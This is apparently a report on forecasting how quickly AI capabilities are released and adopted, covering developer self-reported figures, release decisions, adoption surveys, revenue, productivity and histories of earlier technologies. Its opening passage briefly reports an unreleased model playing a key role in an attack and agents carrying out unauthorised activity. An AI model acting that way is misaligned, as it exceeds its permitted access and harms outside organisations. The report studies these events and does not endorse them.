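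Some models are never released. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not publicly named, played a key role in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI later deactivated it. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Because a model can affect other companies before its release, waiting for a release date is too late for some risks.

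Both leading developers have published figures on how much of their own work AI does. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure measures volume, so a hundred lines of routine tests count for more than a ten-line change that took an engineer a week to work out.

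Anthropic's other figure is meant to measure responsibility. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate AI's contribution.

In *Research acceleration*, published in September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached the milestone of an "automated research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, using tests such as finding out why an experiment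 failed or reducing the time needed to train a small model. Neither the milestone nor these tests measure how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI.

Both companies reported all these figures themselves, and both benefit from looking advanced. Even if accurate, the figures are a poor guide to other firms. An AI developer's staff know the models unusually well and don't have to persuade a purchasing department. Much of their work is also code, which is easy to check, so heavy internal use is better evidence about other software firms than about hospitals or law firms.

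### What pushes a release forward and what holds it back

A developer that keeps a model to itself gives up most of the revenue from it and risks losing customers to a rival. The risk is real because the leaders are close. thezvi notes that Epoch AI's index rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about equally. OpenAI also charged developers 20% less for GPT-6.2 Astra than for its predecessor, which is consistent with competitive pressure, though lower running costs could also explain it.

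Withholding an ability also becomes less useful as cheaper models acquire it. In an OpenAI test using recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code on the target in 31.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter model that OpenAI released eleven weeks later at a fifth of the price, did so in 50.5%. OpenAI can restrict access to both models, but not to competitors' open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI had argued in an April action plan that advanced cyber capability was unlikely to stay concentrated, and that trusted defenders should therefore have broad access to the tools.

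The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones roughly limits how long a restriction can work. In September, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, gave Astra 53 points on its index, while Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. To turn this gap in points into a lag in months, a forecaster can find when a closed model first reached the open model's score on the same version of the index. If the lag is six months, withholding a general ability delays its spread by about six months at most. The lag for a specialised skill such as writing exploits may be quite different.

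Safeguards use computing capacity that could otherwise serve customers. OpenAI monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Limited capacity may explain why its $200-a-month plan offers the fastest mode only with the lighter GPT-6.2 model, while the $500 plan offers it with Astra too. Law played little visible part in the 2026 delays, which OpenAI attributed to its own standards. Its role could grow after New York's RAISE Act, a law on advanced AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

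In 2026, commercial pressure usually outweighed safety rules within weeks when developers were deciding whether to release a model of a given strength at all. The rules had a more lasting effect on specific dangerous functions.

### Supply before demand

Before estimating demand for a new ability, a forecaster should find out whether the ability itself, not just the model that has it, will be on general sale, and at what price and usage limits. If the developer is withholding it, the forecaster needs to know which test result or threshold led to that decision, what the developer would require before releasing it, and how soon a competitor could offer the same ability without the restriction.

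The forecast includes the chance of release as a separate probability. In an invented example, a model good at drafting contracts has a 95% chance of being on general sale within a year, and if it is, a 30% chance that a fifth of lawyers will adopt it by the deadline. The chance of rapid deployment is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%. A model that writes exploits might have a 60% chance of reaching the same level of adoption among security staff if it is sold, but only a 20% chance of general sale, which makes the chance of rapid deployment 12%. Even if adoption were certain once the model went on sale, that figure could not exceed 20%, so the forecaster would learn more from the developer's next system card than from a survey of customers.

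## How fast AI is being adopted, by each measure

Once an AI capability is generally available, the forecast depends on how many people use it and how much they use it. In the spring of 2026, 62% of working-age Americans used generative AI and about 20% of American firms used some kind of AI, but workers used generative AI for only about 6% of working hours. Whether adoption counts as fast depends on which of these measures the forecast is about.

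### People who use AI

The largest adoption figure is ChatGPT's weekly user count. OpenAI reported 400 million users in February 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reported 800 million that October, about a tenth of the world's population. Outsiders can't check the count. It also combines homework, recipes and office work in every country, so it doesn't help much with a forecast about one kind of work.

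Surveys can separate these uses. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* tracks a nationally representative online sample of Americans aged 18 to 64. The share who used generative AI for any purpose rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. In the economists' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, the share of employed people who said they use it for their job rose from 33.3% to 45.2%. Among workers in professional, scientific and technical services, which include law and accounting, Bick and colleagues put the share at 69.5%, up from 52.4% a year earlier.

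Reporting these figures to a decimal place overstates their precision. The economists first reported 39.4% overall adoption for August 2024, five points below the figure now in their series. That revision equals about half a year's growth and could change the outcome of a forecast question when the result is close to the threshold, so the question should specify which version of the data counts.

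The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI at work. According to Fortune (2026), 21% were at least occasional users in 2023, and nearly half used AI at least a few times a year by the autumn of 2025. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* gives 50% for February 2026, with 28% using AI at least a few times a week, including 13% who used it every day. Nearly half of these users therefore used it less than a few times a week.

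### Comparing a chatbot with a computer

The claim that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology rests largely on Bick, Blandin and Deming's comparison with the PC and the internet. The starting dates in that comparison are debatable. Companies were selling home computers by 1977, four years before the IBM PC, and developers could already build products on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, in 2020. With both dates moved back, the PC took seven years to reach 20% and generative AI took four years to reach about 40%, so AI still spread faster. AI's lead is doubtful only if its starting date is moved back and the PC's is left unchanged.

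The difference in cost is a more serious problem for the comparison. The most basic IBM PC cost $1,565, a large sum in 1981, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. People might try a chatbot just to save a few minutes, but they must have expected much more from a computer to buy one. The same adoption rate is therefore much weaker evidence of value for the chatbot than for the PC.

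Some comparisons also change what is being counted. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI's spread among employees with the 20 years the PC took to go from early adopters to a majority of American homes. This compares employees who have used a chatbot with homes that own a computer.

Still, low trial costs speed up adoption, and a forecaster shouldn't remove that effect from the estimate. The comparison with the PC is good evidence that people will try a new ability quickly, but it gives little reason to expect that they will come to depend on it.

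### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used a chatbot only for marketing or accounts could correctly answer no. By this measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% in early 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a research organisation.

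The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the figure became 17.3%. If the two series are joined, adoption appears to jump seven points in two months because the question changed. A single correction factor can't link them, because the gap varies by sector. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, found that the new series was 47% higher than the old one in professional services and 159% higher in manufacturing. Forecasters should treat November 2025 as the start of a new series.

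The share of U.S. firms using AI has risen slowly in Census Bureau surveys. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December to May, with 19.8% in the last survey. Use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok cited later readings, which show a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months.

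The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with 250 or more employ 56% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, finds that the adoption rate rises from 18% to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives found in November 2025 that 78% of the workforce was at firms that used AI, 60 points above the Census Bureau's 18%. Weighting the Census data by employment closes only 14 of those points, so most of the gap must have causes other than the different mix of firms, though Allen thinks the mix probably explains much of it. Executives may know about uses that the person filling in the Census form does not, or they may feel pressure to say that their firm uses AI. Some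 Census respondents may also think the question means only substantial use. Gallup surveyed employees instead, and 47% said in the second quarter of 2026 that their organisation had integrated AI tools, up from 41% a quarter earlier, as quoted by Human Progress.

Much higher figures usually come from unrepresentative samples. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) takes its figure from a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners, all of whom had been through the bank's training programme for small firms. The Census figure for firms with four or fewer employees is under 20%. Even in the Goldman Sachs sample, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their main operations.

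### How much work people do with it

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask workers how much of their time involves generative AI, and the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports the results. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used it for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. Over roughly the same period, the share of all working hours in which it assisted rose from 4.1% to 6.3%.

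The growth in AI-assisted hours came mostly from a 39% increase in the number of weekly users. The share of work time each user spent with AI grew by only about a tenth. Dividing hours by users, and assuming weekly users work about as many hours as everyone else, gives a share of 14.5% at the start and 16% at the end, or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

Daily use is harder to interpret because the trend depends on the starting month. Allen reports that 12% of workers used generative AI every day in November 2025, up from about 9% a year earlier. Mint gives figures from the same researchers of 12.1% for August 2024 and 12.6% for August 2025. If all these figures have the same base, daily use fell in the autumn of 2024 and then recovered, with almost no net growth in fifteen months.

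The most detailed evidence is about particular tasks. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and his co-authors showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, according to a government database, and asked which ones they did and which AI regularly helped with. Equitable Growth's 2026 summary of the study, which has the same title, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but adoption is above 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks and above 70% for none. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job.

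AI's capabilities only partly predict these rates. Measures of "exposure", which score jobs by how much of the work AI could help with, explain roughly half of the variation between occupations in some versions, but they are far off for some jobs. They predict that 61% of medical secretaries will use AI, but only 16.8% do, probably because the job involves sensitive records. Laundry workers use it at about twice the predicted rate. Experience also matters, since people who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks.

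Growth looks very different in company records. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors. The paper measures output in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Total output rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that were already customers in June 2025. Existing customers therefore accounted for about half of the increase, or 300 of the 600 tokens added for every 100 produced in June.

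Token use can rise fourfold in nine months while workers' hours with AI grow slowly, because the two measure different things. A worker can spend the same hour with a chatbot and get a report instead of a paragraph. Newer models may also write longer answers to the same question. ChatGPT Enterprise customers are also unusual, since the American public companies among them are larger than non-customers and spend more on research. Rising token use is a good early sign that organisations are getting AI to produce more text, but not that they are getting more value from it.

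Using Anthropic's records, Appel and colleagues found that the share of Claude conversations in which the user handed over a complete task, with little back-and-forth, rose from 27% in late 2024 to 39% in August 2025. An Anthropic model classified the conversations, and the measured rise was smaller when an older version of the model was used. Among businesses that connect Claude to their software, 77% of use was automated, compared with about half on the chat site.

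The same report also shows how quickly existing users respond to a new ability. Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025. By August, the share of conversations devoted to searching electronic sources had risen about sixteenfold, but only from 0.03% to 0.49%.

### The apparent stall of late 2025

In November 2025, workplace use seemed to have stopped growing. Mint estimated from the old Census question that the share of Americans using AI at work, with firms weighted by employment, had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Use had dropped sharply at businesses with more than 250 employees. Jon Hartley of Stanford and colleagues found in a survey that generative AI use at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Ramp, a financial technology firm, saw AI use among American firms rise to 40% in early 2025 and then level off.

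Mint offered several explanations. Trade wars and uncertain interest rates might be making firms cautious, or AI might be spreading unevenly, as home computers did when adoption slowed in the late 1980s. Middle managers might be quietly ending projects that their superiors wanted. In one survey, 87% of executives used AI at work, but only 57% of managers and 27% of other employees did. Users might also be disappointed. In another poll, 45% of executives said returns from AI projects were below expectations, and only 10% said they were above.

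The 2026 data don't support a general stall. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series, AI use at work rose every quarter, from 35.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 45.2% a year later. It grew fastest in the quarter when headlines reported a stall. Gallup's figure also kept rising. ChatGPT Enterprise records from the same months show existing customers using much more AI, which is hard to reconcile with widespread disappointment.

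The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, still lists a decrease in Hartley's survey, while Gallup and Bick's team report increases towards 50%. Hartley's 2025 decrease seems more likely to reflect a change in who answered the survey than about a fifth of the people using AI at work giving it up in three months. The Census fall is harder to dismiss and may have been a real pause among firms using AI in production. The Bureau replaced its question that same month, so we can't tell whether the old series would have recovered.

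### What customers pay

Revenue is a useful check on surveys because people can easily overstate their use of AI when asked. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Auditors must check the full-year accounts in such a filing, but half-year figures are usually unaudited. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* cites an unaudited figure from Bloomberg of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. That growth is still very fast, but slower than in the second quarter, when the first-half total implies that revenue more than doubled.

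Press reports more often give a run rate, which is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Run rates are unaudited and can mislead if the month was unusual. In August, Reuters cited a source who put Anthropic's run rate above $65 billion at the end of July. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67 billion, so that report was probably about right. Axios reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, but Axios did not name its sources, and OpenAI has not published accounts to check the figure against.

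Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so it measures intensity of use better than revenue from fixed subscriptions would. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few heavy users can produce rapid growth while most firms change little. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, a threshold below the cost of one senior employee at a company of that size.

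The total is also small compared with what investors need. Mint cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI revenue would have to reach about $650 billion a year to justify spending on data centres and other infrastructure up to 2030. AI revenue was about $50 billion in late 2025. If the figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are right, the two companies now earn at a rate of about $137 billion a year, which is nearly three times the late 2025 figure but only about a fifth of the $650 billion.

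### Effects on output

Software offers the clearest view of what happens between using AI and producing more. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan described their study in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

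Both figures can be true because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose it takes up 36% of that work, and deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it take up the other 64%. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast (a 180% rise) and everything else takes as long as before, the same team can produce about 30% more releases. A consultant quoted by Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, likewise says that AI has sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it. The flat downloads suggest demand is a further limit, since producing more software doesn't necessarily make people want more of it.

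McKinsey's surveys show a similar gap at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* reported that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37%. According to Asianet Newsable, a later McKinsey report found that 89% of organisations used AI in at least one business function, but only 46% had moved beyond pilot projects. Outside a small group of high performers, only about a quarter had redesigned their workflows. Profits may rise once more firms redesign theirs, but the flat 37% is equally consistent with agents that don't pay for themselves.

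Executives report smaller gains from AI than workers do. An NBER study of about 6,000 firms in four countries, described in @IT's Japanese news report *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), found that 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and that the average effect on sales per employee was 0.29%. American workers told Bick's team that generative AI saved 2.2% of all working hours. If firms turned all that time into output, the effect would be more than seven times what executives report. Workers may be overestimating the savings, or they may not be using the time they save to produce more. The two surveys also cover different countries and periods.

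Peck reports a bleaker claim by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that AI has had "zero financial payoff" outside technology. Slok's evidence is that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at large American companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. But many things affect both figures, and a gain of 0.3% would be too small to detect in them, so they are stronger evidence against a large effect than a small one.

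### The measures against the yardstick

In the table, adoption counts as "rapid" if it reaches 20% of potential users within three to five years of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The five years end in November 2027, so a measure below 20% could still qualify.

| Measure | Source | Latest value | Earlier value | 20% reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population using ChatGPT weekly | OpenAI | About 10% (October 2025) | About 5% (February 2025) | Not by October 2025 |
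| US adults using generative AI | Bick and colleagues | 61.8% (Q2 2026) | 51.9% (Q2 2025) | Yes, by August 2024 |
| US workers using it for their job | Bick and colleagues | 45.2% (Q2 2026) | 35.1% (Q2 2025) | Yes, by August 2024 |
| US workers using AI daily | Gallup | 13% (February 2026) | 12% (autumn 2025) | Not yet |
| US firms using AI in any function | Census Bureau | About 22% (August 2026) | 18% (December 2025) | Yes, narrowly |
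| US working hours assisted | FRED Blog | 6.3% (2026) | 4.1% (2024) | Not yet |
| Large firms scaling agents | McKinsey | 40% (2026) | 27% (2025) | Yes |
| Firms reporting any effect on profit | McKinsey | 37% (2026) | 37% (2025) | Yes, but flat |
| Executives reporting an effect on productivity | @IT | 11% (2023–2025) | None | No |

Coding activity, software releases and revenue are missing because the yardstick applies only to shares. The Census figure is broader than it looks because the Bureau counts older kinds of AI, such as voice recognition, which firms were using long before ChatGPT.

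These figures describe AI in general, but a capability jump usually affects a few tasks, so the study of individual tasks is the best guide to a forecast about one new ability. In that study, more than 40% of tasks had adoption above 20% within three and a half years of ChatGPT's launch. The rest include driving trucks and collecting samples from patients, which a chatbot cannot do, so the share would be higher among tasks that AI can perform. Adoption for a particular task is still a much stricter measure than whether someone uses AI at all.

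## How often and how fast earlier technologies spread

Judging whether AI's adoption figures are high or low requires comparing them with those of other technologies. For a promising new ability outside AI, the probability of wide use within five years is the probability that it ever spreads widely multiplied by the probability that, if it does, it does so within five years. Researchers have timed many successes, so they can estimate the second probability fairly directly, but the first is harder to estimate because few people have counted the failures.

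### How long the successes took

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), Gross, Hanna and colleagues timed 13 technologies from invention to wide use. They wanted to know how soon new low-carbon technologies could reduce emissions, and they included consumer goods such as the mobile phone for comparison. They generally dated an invention from the first laboratory test of a prototype. They counted a technology as widely used once the number of units in use reached 20% of its peak, or of the latest number if use was still growing. For power stations, they measured generating capacity instead of units.

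The median technology took 32 years to go from prototype to wide use, with times ranging from 20 years for the LCD television to 69 for the car. The median time from prototype to market was 18 years, and from market to wide use it was also 18 years (medians of the parts need not add up to the median of the whole). Some prototypes came long after the science behind them. The count for solar power starts in 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a practical silicon cell, but scientists had known since the 1870s that light produces a current in selenium.

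| Technology and market | Prototype | On the market | 20% of peak use | Years from prototype | Years from market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas turbine power station (UK) | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 46 | 5 |
| Video recorder (UK) | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 27 | 8 |
| LED light (UK) | 1992 | 2002 | Not by 2016 | Over 24 | Over 14 |
| LCD television (world) | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 | 15 |
| Cash card and machine (UK) | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 | 15 |
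| Lithium-ion battery (world) | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 27 | 15 |
| Mobile phone (US) | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 | 16 |
| Cathode-ray television (US) | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 44 | 18 |
| Wind power (Denmark) | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 40 | 18 |
| Solar power (Germany) | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 | 18 |
| Nuclear power (France) | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 | 21 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb (UK) | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 32 | 27 |
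| Car (US) | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 | 46 |

None of the 13 technologies came close to "rapid" deployment when measured from the prototype. Only the gas turbine reached 20% within five years of market launch, and the next fastest, the video recorder, took eight.

The gas turbine is a special case because European rules restricted the use of gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Manufacturers had been selling large turbines of this type in Japan and France since 1970, so when the restriction ended and Britain opened its electricity market to competition, power companies bought a product that others had already tested. Gross and colleagues include the 15 restricted years in the market stage when they calculate their medians, which makes that stage 20 years long for the gas turbine. A similar case would be a developer withholding an AI ability for safety reasons. If the product keeps improving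 in the meantime, use could rise very quickly once the restriction ends.

The car's 46 years are also misleading, because the threshold for wide use depends on how many vehicles Americans owned later. They had 258 million household vehicles in 2014, so the car "reached wide use" in 1954, when they had about a fifth as many, 53 million. That was already about one vehicle for every three people, in a country of about 163 million. Counting the share of families with a car would have dated wide use decades earlier. Gross and colleagues were surprised by the result, and attribute it to the growth of population and incomes over the century. Television has the same problem. The 43 million sets of 1956 were nearly enough for one in every American home, but by the 1990s there were about five times as many, since people had bought second and third sets.

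For products whose sales are still growing, the error goes the other way. Their eventual peak is unknown, so using 20% of the current level gives too early a date. The 13 figures are therefore accurate to within perhaps a decade, and are least reliable for the oldest and newest products.

Disagreements about how fast technologies spread often stem from different definitions of when the spread starts and what counts as wide use. Researchers have set the threshold for wide use anywhere from 1% to 50% of the market. Benjamin Sovacool, who argues that energy transitions can be quick, cites French nuclear power as an example, and others have added Danish wind power. Gross and colleagues put these transitions at 39 and 40 years, respectively. Both look much faster if the count starts with the first commercial plant, and faster still if it starts when a government decided to build many more.

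### Why replacements moved faster

Products that did an existing job better spread sooner than products that did a new one. Gross and colleagues found that the median time from prototype to wide use was 27 years for the five replacement products, which include LED lights and LCD televisions, and 35.5 years for the four novel products, such as the car and the video recorder.

Television shows why. The first sets were useless without broadcasters, transmitters and programmes, and took 44 years to go from prototype to wide use. LCD sets took 20 years. Broadcasting was already in place, buyers knew what a television was for and could compare the new set with the old one in the shop, and prices fell fast. In the terms used for AI, a novel product has to wait for complements that a later replacement can use from the start.

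Power stations were slower than either group, with a median of 43 years. They last for decades, so owners rarely need to replace them, and engineers need time to learn how to build large ones. Users can't tell whether their electricity comes from a wind turbine or a coal plant, so they have little reason to demand the change.

The difference between novel and replacement products might, however, be due to period rather than product type, because all five replacement products date from 1970 or later and all four novel ones from before 1970. Two of the novel products, the cash card and the video recorder, took less than 30 years, which also weakens the comparison.

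Novel products took a median of 21 years to reach the market and replacements took 10, but after launch the medians were nearly the same, at 16.5 and 15 years. This suggests that novelty mainly delays the launch. Once an AI system is on sale, the fact that it replaces something familiar is a weak reason to expect faster adoption. Whether people already have everything else they need to use it is a better guide.

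### Whether the lags have shortened

Gross and colleagues noticed that their more recent products had mostly spread faster, but cautioned that a larger sample would be needed to confirm it. Part of the trend comes from how they chose the sample. A product invented in 1988 could appear in a 2018 list of successes only if it had spread within 30 years, so products from that year that will take 50 years were left out. The car, invented in 1885, could have taken 130 years and still been included. Recent successes would therefore look quicker even if the true lags had stayed the same for a century.

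Better evidence comes from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), in which the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Their adoption lag is the time from a technology's invention to its arrival in a country, a much lower standard than 20% use. The average lag over the last two centuries was 45 years, counting poor countries where technologies often arrived late. Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention than older ones.

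Earlier arrival does not guarantee heavy use. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used each technology had widened. Generative AI shows a similar pattern among American workers. Nearly half use it at work, but it assists with only about 6% of working hours. A forecaster can reasonably expect a new capability to reach its first users sooner than a comparable one would have a century ago, but has much less reason, based on this history, to expect those users to rely on it sooner.

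### What followed ten sudden jumps

Most of the technologies in these studies improved gradually, so they may be poor guides to what happens after a sudden jump. The ten large, robust jumps that AI Impacts found, each more than a hundred years ahead of a clear trend, are a closer match. Grace describes what became of some of them but does not classify the outcomes. This report classifies them below, using general history for what she does not cover.

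An event counts as "yes" if, five years later, the people or organisations the new ability was meant for were using it routinely, no matter how many of them there were. A single demonstration does not count, and neither does use that had ended by then.

| Event | Routine use five years later? | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | No | Four record-breaking pyramids followed within about a century, then nothing taller for nearly 4,000 years |
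| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | No | Lost money for years; a larger ship took about 40 years |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | No | Failed after about a month |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Yes | Commercial service began that summer and continued |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | No | The German army dismantled it the same year |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | No | Scheduled aeroplane services began in 1939 |
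| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Yes | Carried traffic from its opening; the world's busiest road bridge in 2016 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Yes | The United States used two within a month of the first test, then built a stockpile |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Yes | Both superpowers had missiles ready to launch by 1962 |
| High-temperature superconductor, 1987 | No | Decades of research, but mostly specialised uses |

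Four of the ten pass. With a ten-year deadline, the Atlantic telegraph would also pass, whichever cable the forecaster started from. A twenty-year deadline would add scheduled flights across the Atlantic, for a total of six.

In each of the four successes, one organisation paid for the whole project and already knew why it wanted the result. The American government spent $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on the first nuclear weapons. A public authority built the George Washington Bridge across a river that large numbers of people wanted to cross. The telegraph company was private, but it joined two land networks that already carried messages, so its customers did not have to buy or learn anything new.

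The failures lacked demand, reliability or complements. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the Great Eastern to carry passengers and cargo to the Far East, but there were never enough of either to put the ship on that route. On the Atlantic, its holds were never full, and faster ships suited passengers better. When a rock tore its hull open, no American dry dock was big enough to repair it. The owners sold the ship in 1864, and the buyers used it to lay the second telegraph cable, where its size was useful. People may use a capability for something its makers did not have in mind, but a forecast that the ship would succeed in the Far Eastern trade would still have been wrong.

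The first transatlantic telegraph cable shows why a successful demonstration is a poor guide to deployment. New Yorkers held a parade for the cable in 1858, but it failed within about a month. Replacing it took eight years, mostly because the project lacked support. In the last year of that delay, a new cable broke after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The businessman Cyrus Field led all five attempts and put in much of his own money. A forecaster who dismissed the technology in 1859 would have seemed right for seven years before the replacement succeeded.

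The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, against a previous record of about one mile. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians from a great distance, and to get that range it accepted a gun that carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. No other customer wanted that much range with those drawbacks.

Of the ten technologies, the superconductor is most like a scientific breakthrough in AI. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only when very cold. Most physicists thought the upper limit was about 30 kelvin until 1986, when researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at that temperature. The following year another ceramic worked at over 90 kelvin, warm enough to be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap. By 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin. Everyone was following temperature, but progress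 on it did not solve the problem of manufacture. The new materials are brittle and hard to make into long wires, and most hospital scanners still use older superconductors that must be kept much colder.

The 40% success rate is based on only ten events. If they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The events also aren't fully independent, since the two cables belonged to the same project. Counting the cables as one event that began in 1858 changes the result to three successes out of nine.

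The rule is also much more lenient than the 20% convention for rapid adoption. In 1950 only the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, far below a fifth of the world's armed forces. Most people could not at first afford a transatlantic telegram. The bridge is the only one of the ten that many ordinary people were using within five years. The ten events are therefore evidence of how often a sudden jump comes into service at all, but very weak evidence of how often millions of people adopt it.

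### Wide use without a jump

Some technologies that changed everyday life don't appear among the jumps. Grace's group expected penicillin to have caused a jump in the syphilis figures, but found none in American cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have been using penicillin widely. Among patients who took either drug, penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective than the medicine it replaced. But it was far less unpleasant to take, so more people got treated.

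Penicillin is a useful comparison for AI because its advantage was ease of use, which a test of effectiveness would have missed. An AI model that scores no higher than its predecessor, but needs less instruction or works inside a program people already have, might spread faster than one that gets a record score.

After Eli Whitney invented his cotton gin, a machine for removing seeds from cotton, people kept using other methods for at least sixty years. The group's best guess is that the gin brought a moderate jump in the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, though the data are poor. American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before the gin and continued on about the same path. The popular story that the gin transformed the American South almost overnight leaves out the decades of mixed use, and a forecaster who learned about diffusion from such stories would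 greatly overestimate how fast technologies spread.

### The hype cycle

People often forecast the fate of a new technology using the hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner offers clients as a guide to which innovations will become commercially viable. Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced it in 1995. In this model, a breakthrough attracts publicity, and expectations peak before most firms have acted. Early projects then disappoint, investors lose interest and some suppliers fail. In this "trough of disillusionment", the surviving suppliers improve their products. Firms gradually work out what the technology is good for, and mainstream adoption follows.

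Unlike an S-curve of adoption, which shows the number of users, Gartner's hype cycle shows expectations. Most of its rise and fall happens before substantial adoption begins, so a technology can get heavy publicity while hardly anyone uses it. People sometimes read the chart as a guarantee that adoption will follow the disappointment.

Railways and the internet are the standard examples of an investment boom paying for infrastructure that outlasts it. In nineteenth-century Britain, railway shares soared and then crashed, but the railway companies used the capital they had raised to build lines across the country. In 2000 the market for internet shares collapsed and 135 large internet companies failed, but telecoms firms had already spent billions on fibre-optic cables that carry today's traffic.

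Critics argue that such examples are exceptions. The blogger David Gerard, who wrote about the chart because cryptocurrency promoters kept using it to excuse failure, traces it to a 1992 article by Howard Fosdick. Fosdick observed that publicity for a technology peaks well before the technology is useful to a company's computer department. He wanted to help managers tell which technologies would fail, and didn't assume that the rest of the curve would follow. Gerard adds that a trough is the worst time to predict a recovery, because that is when evidence of usefulness is missing.

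Gerard also agrees with a reader who noticed that the curve starts with everything that attracted publicity but, after the trough, follows only the technologies that succeeded. The average path therefore always ends in success. Gartner's later reports do allow for technologies that become "obsolete before plateau", meaning they fail in the market or something better overtakes them.

### Tests of the hype cycle

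The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed two decades of Gartner's annual Hype Cycle charts. Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) reprints the opening of his article, which starts with the 1995 chart. Of the technologies on that chart, object-oriented programming became commonplace, emergent computing disappeared from public discussion, and speech recognition looked almost ready but took decades longer to mature.

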